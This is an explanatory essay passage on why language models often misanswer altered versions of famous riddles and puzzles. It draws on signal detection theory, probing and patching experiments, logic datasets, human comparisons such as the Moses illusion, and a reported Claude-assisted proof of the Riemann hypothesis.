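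Jang and colleagues describe three ways this happens. A model may keep reinterpreting a plain sentence, attend to only part of the instructions, or treat the unusual condition as a typing or translation error. To test the third, they told Qwen3 32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the text. Accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the wording of the hint. Treating the condition as an error may therefore cause some of the wrong answers, but most of them remained with the hint.

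Cutting the reasoning off after 2,000 tokens helped more, raising accuracy on these problems to 51.5%, but it lowered accuracy on the original AIME problems from 72.8% to 28.7%. A user who doesn't know in advance whether a problem has an unusual condition can't choose the right limit.

Newer models benefit more from reasoning, at least on probability problems. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models with and without reasoning. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook exercises but 59% on 20 problems with counterintuitive answers. On the counterintuitive problems, reasoning clearly helped every model except Mistral Large 3, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored highest at 84%.

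When several famous paradoxes were given a new story but kept the same mathematics, models' accuracy fell by more than 20% on average, and it fell most for models without reasoning. These errors are cases of over-separation, in which a model treats equivalent problems as different.

One of the disguised problems reverses the answer. In the original Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, which hide a car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat, and switching doors then wins the car two times out of three. In the altered version, the animals are sheep, and the contestant wants one particular "golden sheep" that the host can't tell from the other. The host opens a door with an ordinary sheep. Each of the three possible first picks has a probability of 1/3 before that:

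- If the contestant picked the golden sheep, the host has to show the ordinary one, so this case keeps its full weight of 1/3.
- If the contestant picked the car, the host shows the ordinary sheep half the time, which gives a weight of 1/6.
- If the contestant picked the ordinary sheep, the host can't show it, so the weight is 0.

The chance that the contestant already has the golden sheep is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so it is better not to switch, but several models answered "switch".

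Avena and colleagues found that reasoning helps recent models with problems that invite a familiar mistake. Their results don't show how GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 would do on the 30 altered riddles with reasoning on, and both models already have successors. On those riddles, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 86% is the best evidence that a model can learn a famous riddle well and still answer the altered version correctly.

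## Recognising a kind of question versus noticing the detail that decides it

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answer nearly all the famous riddles correctly, but only Gemini usually gets the altered versions right. Recognising a kind of question and noticing the detail that decides it are different abilities, and ordinary questions don't show which of them a model has.

*Recognising a kind of question* means giving the type of answer that such questions usually need. A model shows this ability when it gives that type of answer across different wordings and new examples, such as a riddle it has never seen. *Noticing the deciding detail* means changing the answer when a small edit changes the correct answer, and keeping it when the edit makes no difference. A model shows this when it answers both questions in minimal pairs correctly and keeps its answer after irrelevant edits of a similar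 size.

The usual type of answer is correct for an ordinary question, so a model can succeed without checking the details. Suppose 98 of every 100 questions that look like riddles need a trick, and the other two have literal answers. A model that always finds the right trick but never checks whether the question needs one scores 98%. It scores 100% on a test of genuine riddles, the same as a model that does check, but zero on a test of riddles altered to have literal answers.

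The two abilities aren't fully separate. Only a reader who recognises what the cowboy riddle is about can tell that the day he leaves matters and the colour of his hat doesn't.

### Telling the versions apart and leaning towards tricks

A model may give a trick answer to an altered riddle because it can't tell the riddle from the original. Or it may partly tell them apart but favour trick answers so strongly that it gives one anyway. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists adapted from radar research to study human perception and judgement, measures the ability to tell the riddles apart separately from the bias towards trick answers.

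The theory assumes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence that a trick is needed, and that the model uses a trick when the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence varies between questions, following one bell curve for genuine riddles and another for altered ones. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

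d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of genuine riddles that get a trick answer, and F is the share of altered riddles that get one. The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Averaged over the nine models in the riddle study, H was 82.7% and F was 49.7%. Since z(0.827) is 0.94 and z(0.497) is −0.01, d′ is 0.95 and c is −0.47. The negative c means that the models leaned towards tricks. The changed details still affected their answers, because a model that responded only to the look of a riddle would use tricks equally often on both versions and have a d′ of zero.

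The table adds the 100 people in the study and three of the models.

| | Tricks on genuine riddles | Tricks on altered riddles | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 82.7% | 49.7% | 0.95 | −0.47 |
| 100 people | 63.3% | 11.6% | 1.5 | +0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 3.4% | 3.8 | −0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.8% | 37.3% | 1.6 | −0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 77.8% | 1.2 | −1.4 |

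People told the versions apart better than the average model did, and they leaned towards literal answers almost as strongly as the average model leaned towards tricks. The average is only an illustration, because the models differ so much. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used tricks equally often on genuine riddles, but Gemini's sensitivity (d′) was about three times as high. Even with a neutral threshold, Claude would still choose the wrong approach for about 27% of the riddles, because its d′ is 1.2.

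These figures are rough. The single-model rates are Fascendini and colleagues' statistical estimates for a typical riddle, so they aren't strictly comparable with the raw averages. Five of the 30 originals have literal answers, so a trick answer to one of those isn't really a success. The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, but Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on 168,000 factual judgements and found unequal widths in all of them. When the widths differ, the calculated d′ changes with the threshold even if the model's ability stays the same. The small gap between the two Claude models may therefore not reflect a difference in ability, but the gap between them and Gemini is probably too large to explain this way.

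Dong and colleagues found that models with nearly the same accuracy can err in opposite directions. In deciding whether to use a software tool, Gemma 2 9B had a balanced accuracy of 65% and Phi-3.5 mini had 64%. Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

The researchers' own test consists largely of minimal pairs. One pair is about whether using a humidifier is wise, with the room "very dry" in one question and "dangerously wet" in the other. Both questions need the same knowledge of humidifiers, so the state of the room decides the answer. Across 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, but size did not determine the criterion.

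Adding a vector to the hidden states of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model moved the criterion directly, raising tool use from 37% to 55%, although accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Training models to imitate altered copies of themselves also moved the criterion, without significantly changing sensitivity. A similar change might stop a model from overusing tricks on altered riddles, but unless its sensitivity also improved, it would miss more genuine riddles.

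### The argument that models only match patterns

Many researchers take errors on altered questions as a sign that models don't reason. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that such failures hint that models may be "pattern matchers rather than genuine reasoners". Fascendini and colleagues suggest that success on genuine riddles may reflect memory rather than a flexible choice of strategy. Both state the point cautiously. A bolder version of the argument runs as follows:

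1. Models fail when someone changes one detail of a familiar question.
2. A system that understood the detail would not fail.
3. Therefore the models' success on the original question was recall.

Models often get the altered riddles wrong, but the average model answered about half of them correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86% correctly. Some of the remaining errors come from ambiguous questions.

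Models did better on the riddles they had memorised and worse on altered versions of those riddles, which is independent evidence of recall. But failing an altered question doesn't by itself show the original answer came from memory, because someone who can derive a formula may still apply it out of habit to a case it doesn't cover.

The claim that understanding would prevent failure is the most doubtful step, because a system can take in a detail and still give the wrong answer.

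### Three explanations for a missed detail

A model may fail to encode the changed detail in a form that its later layers can use. It may encode the detail, but the link between the familiar question and its stock answer may outweigh it. Or it may register the detail but treat it as a mistake by the person asking. These possibilities resemble the faults described earlier, in which a model encodes a question badly, activates the right task too weakly or overrides a correct state. Only a failure to encode the detail would clearly support the claim that the model didn't understand the question.

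Models that write out their reasoning usually encode the deciding detail even when they answer wrongly. Jang and colleagues calculated accuracy on their altered puzzles using only the responses that identified the altered condition early. The table shows the results with reasoning turned on.

| Model | Responses that identified the condition | Correct answers among those responses |
|---|---|---|
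| Qwen3 32B | 96% | 38% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 66% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 56% |

Many of these responses still gave wrong answers. The low share for o4-mini in the first column is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't show users the model's full reasoning, and the visible text may leave out a condition that the model used.

Jang and colleagues also measured whether each paragraph of reasoning was more similar to the solution of the original problem or the altered one. Accuracy stayed about the same until roughly 40% of the paragraphs resembled the original solution, then dropped sharply. In the wrong answers, the resemblance grew as the reasoning continued. This fits the idea that a familiar solution gradually outweighs a condition the model has already identified. However, a response heading for the original answer will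 resemble the original solution anyway, so the resemblance may result from the error rather than cause it.

Malek and colleagues found that models do better when an altered puzzle has an unfamiliar setting. This doesn't show how memory of the famous original interferes, because a new setting would help whether that memory obscured the altered detail, outweighed it or made it look like a mistake.

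#### When the detail is the word "not"

Deciding between these explanations requires looking inside the network. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) did this for negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true because Bokaro is in India. Across 748 pairs of true and false statements, a probe separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six base models, with a d′ of 4.54, the highest value the test could measure.

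Some of the models' own answers were much worse, with a d′ of 0.80 for OLMo 2 7B and −0.88 for Apertus 1.5 8B. A negative d′ means the model tended to assign false statements a higher probability of being true than it assigned true statements. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, the scores rose to 3.36 and 4.54.

Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of the statements but didn't use it in their answers. The perfect probe scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem because, as in Haller and colleagues' test, every statement in the set was negated, so a probe could ignore "not" and reverse the label. Laubrock also found that a probe trained on statements without negation ranked the negated ones the wrong way round in both base models, which supports this objection.

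The patching results suggest that the fault lay in different places in the two models. Laubrock copied only the statement's hidden states from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model, which at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. The base model's later layers could therefore use the negation once the statement was encoded differently. In Apertus, the same kind of patch transferred at most 23%, while copying the layer 10 states of the tokens after the statement transferred 96%. Those tokens' states already contain information gathered from the statement, so the patch doesn't identify the calculation that went wrong, but it does show that two models can make a similar error for different internal reasons.

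#### A test that could separate the explanations

A similar experiment on the altered riddles could show why models miss the details. Researchers would train a probe on a mixture of original and altered riddles, so that reversing the labels wouldn't help, and test it on riddles that were not in its training data. They would then patch in a clear encoding of the changed detail, taken from a prompt where the model used it correctly. Finally, they would tell the model that the question contains no mistakes. The explanations predict different results:

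| Explanation | Probe for the changed detail | Patch of the detail's encoding | Assurance that there are no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detail is not usably encoded | fails | corrects the answer | has little effect |
| The stock answer outweighs it | succeeds | has little effect | has little effect |
| The model treats it as a mistake | succeeds | has little effect | corrects the answer |

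To confirm that the stock answer outweighs the detail, researchers could also weaken the components that promote the stock answer and check whether the literal answer replaces it. The assurance is the least precise of these tests because it may also make a model rely more on the text in general. It corrected only some of the errors in Jang and colleagues' experiments.

### A logical form applied against common knowledge

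A model can also miss a deciding detail when there is no famous answer to recall. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025), in *RULEBREAKERS*, tested this with short arguments such as:

- Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Germany. Anne is not in Germany. Therefore, Anne is in Stockholm.
- Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden. Anne is not in Sweden. Therefore, Anne is in Stockholm.

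Both arguments have the form "P or Q; not Q; therefore P", which is valid in formal logic. But Stockholm is in Sweden, so most people would accept the conclusion about Germany and reject the one about Sweden. The dataset contains 12,800 such pairs, covering two logical forms and various cities, animals, instruments and sports. The researchers put each argument to seven models in ten phrasings and asked whether the conclusion followed.

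The models almost always accepted the ordinary conclusions, but they often accepted the impossible ones too. Paired accuracy ranged from 7% for Gemma 2 27B to 61% for Llama 3 8B, and random guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o and Gemma both scored below 25%, even though they answered all the ordinary questions correctly and would have ranked at the top on those alone.

Ignorance doesn't explain these errors, because the researchers excluded cities that any of the models failed to place in the right country. Gemma was the most certain of the cities' countries and still had the lowest paired accuracy. Inattention to the second premise, such as "Anne is not in Sweden", doesn't fully explain the errors either. The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave this premise, and models that gave it more weight often did better, but Gemma was again an exception.

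The models seem to have partly distinguished the cases. When Gemma wrongly accepted a conclusion, it gave "yes" or "true" an average probability of 98.0%, compared with 99.996% when it was right to accept. The other five open models showed the same pattern. Chan and colleagues call this a latent ability to tell the arguments apart. In signal detection terms, the models have some sensitivity but a strong bias towards "yes". The averages don't show how much the two sets of probabilities overlap, so it is unclear how many errors a different threshold would correct.

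The answer key is also open to dispute. Anyone who is in Stockholm or elsewhere in Sweden is in Sweden, so the two premises about Sweden contradict each other. In classical logic, every conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a logician could defend answering "yes" to the phrasings that ask whether the premises "entail" the conclusion. Chan and colleagues instead judge answers by what people typically conclude, a standard they take from earlier psychological studies.

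Even so, the results are hard to classify as either recall or understanding. The models are unlikely to have memorised thousands of arguments about particular people and cities, so they apparently applied a general rule to new names. But they often failed to notice when the names made the conclusion impossible.

### The same kind of lapse in people

People miss deciding details too. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", although they know the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the *Moses illusion*. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use? (2023)* gives a similar example about the cartoon dog Snoopy. People often don't object when a question calls him a cat, but are more likely to notice if it calls him a mouse. One explanation is that readers compare a question with their memory only loosely, so they accept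 a word whose meaning is close enough.

The philosophy paper *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the Moses illusion to argue that isolated errors don't show that a language model lacks an ability. What a system can do (its competence) may differ from what it does on a particular occasion (its performance). When people answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, nobody concludes that they don't understand the story. This is a good reply to the claim that a system that understood a detail would never miss it.

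But the reply needs evidence that the model has the competence. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) looked for it with a follow-up question. The researchers asked models, for example, which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí" without objecting, they started again and asked where the church is. One version of GPT-3 was misled by 72% of such questions.

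*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) reports that such errors disappeared in GPT-4. The researchers also wrote new questions, such as where whales have their gills, so GPT-4 couldn't have succeeded just by remembering the answer to the Moses question. Yet much newer models still fail on altered riddles, possibly because these contain nothing false, while the Moses question contains a false statement that a model can learn to look for and correct.

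In the riddle study, people rarely made the models' typical mistake. Human lapses show that a person can understand something and still get it wrong, but a model's errors may have a different cause.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds

Language models' recent results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with the claim that they only recall. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

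Claude couldn't have recalled the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from its training data, because no proof was known. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which Alpöge says that he guided the approach but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

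The usual method fails on a decisive point, so adapting the 1969 proof required more than recognising a familiar kind of problem. People who believe models can reason can fairly cite this as evidence. If a model can contribute new steps to such a proof, its mistakes about cowboys and eggs don't show that it can't reason.

People who emphasise pattern matching can reply that an expert chose the approach and already knew where the old method failed. Lean also rejects invalid steps, so a system that works with it can find its mistakes and try again. A model that answers a riddle once, with a one-sentence explanation, gets no such feedback. Understanding AI also suggests that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

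Much of the disagreement depends on what "pattern matching" means. The proof is a clear counterexample if the term means retrieving a stored answer. If it means combining learned regularities in new ways, it may describe the proof, but it may also describe much of human reasoning, in which case it doesn't imply that models don't reason. The altered riddles support the narrower claim that models often apply a familiar approach without checking whether it fits the question.

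The proof and the riddle scores also come from very different conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the riddles without a reasoning mode or a chance to check its work. Researchers could measure how much those conditions matter by giving the model that produced the proof the same altered riddles, with and without time to reason and a way to test its answers.
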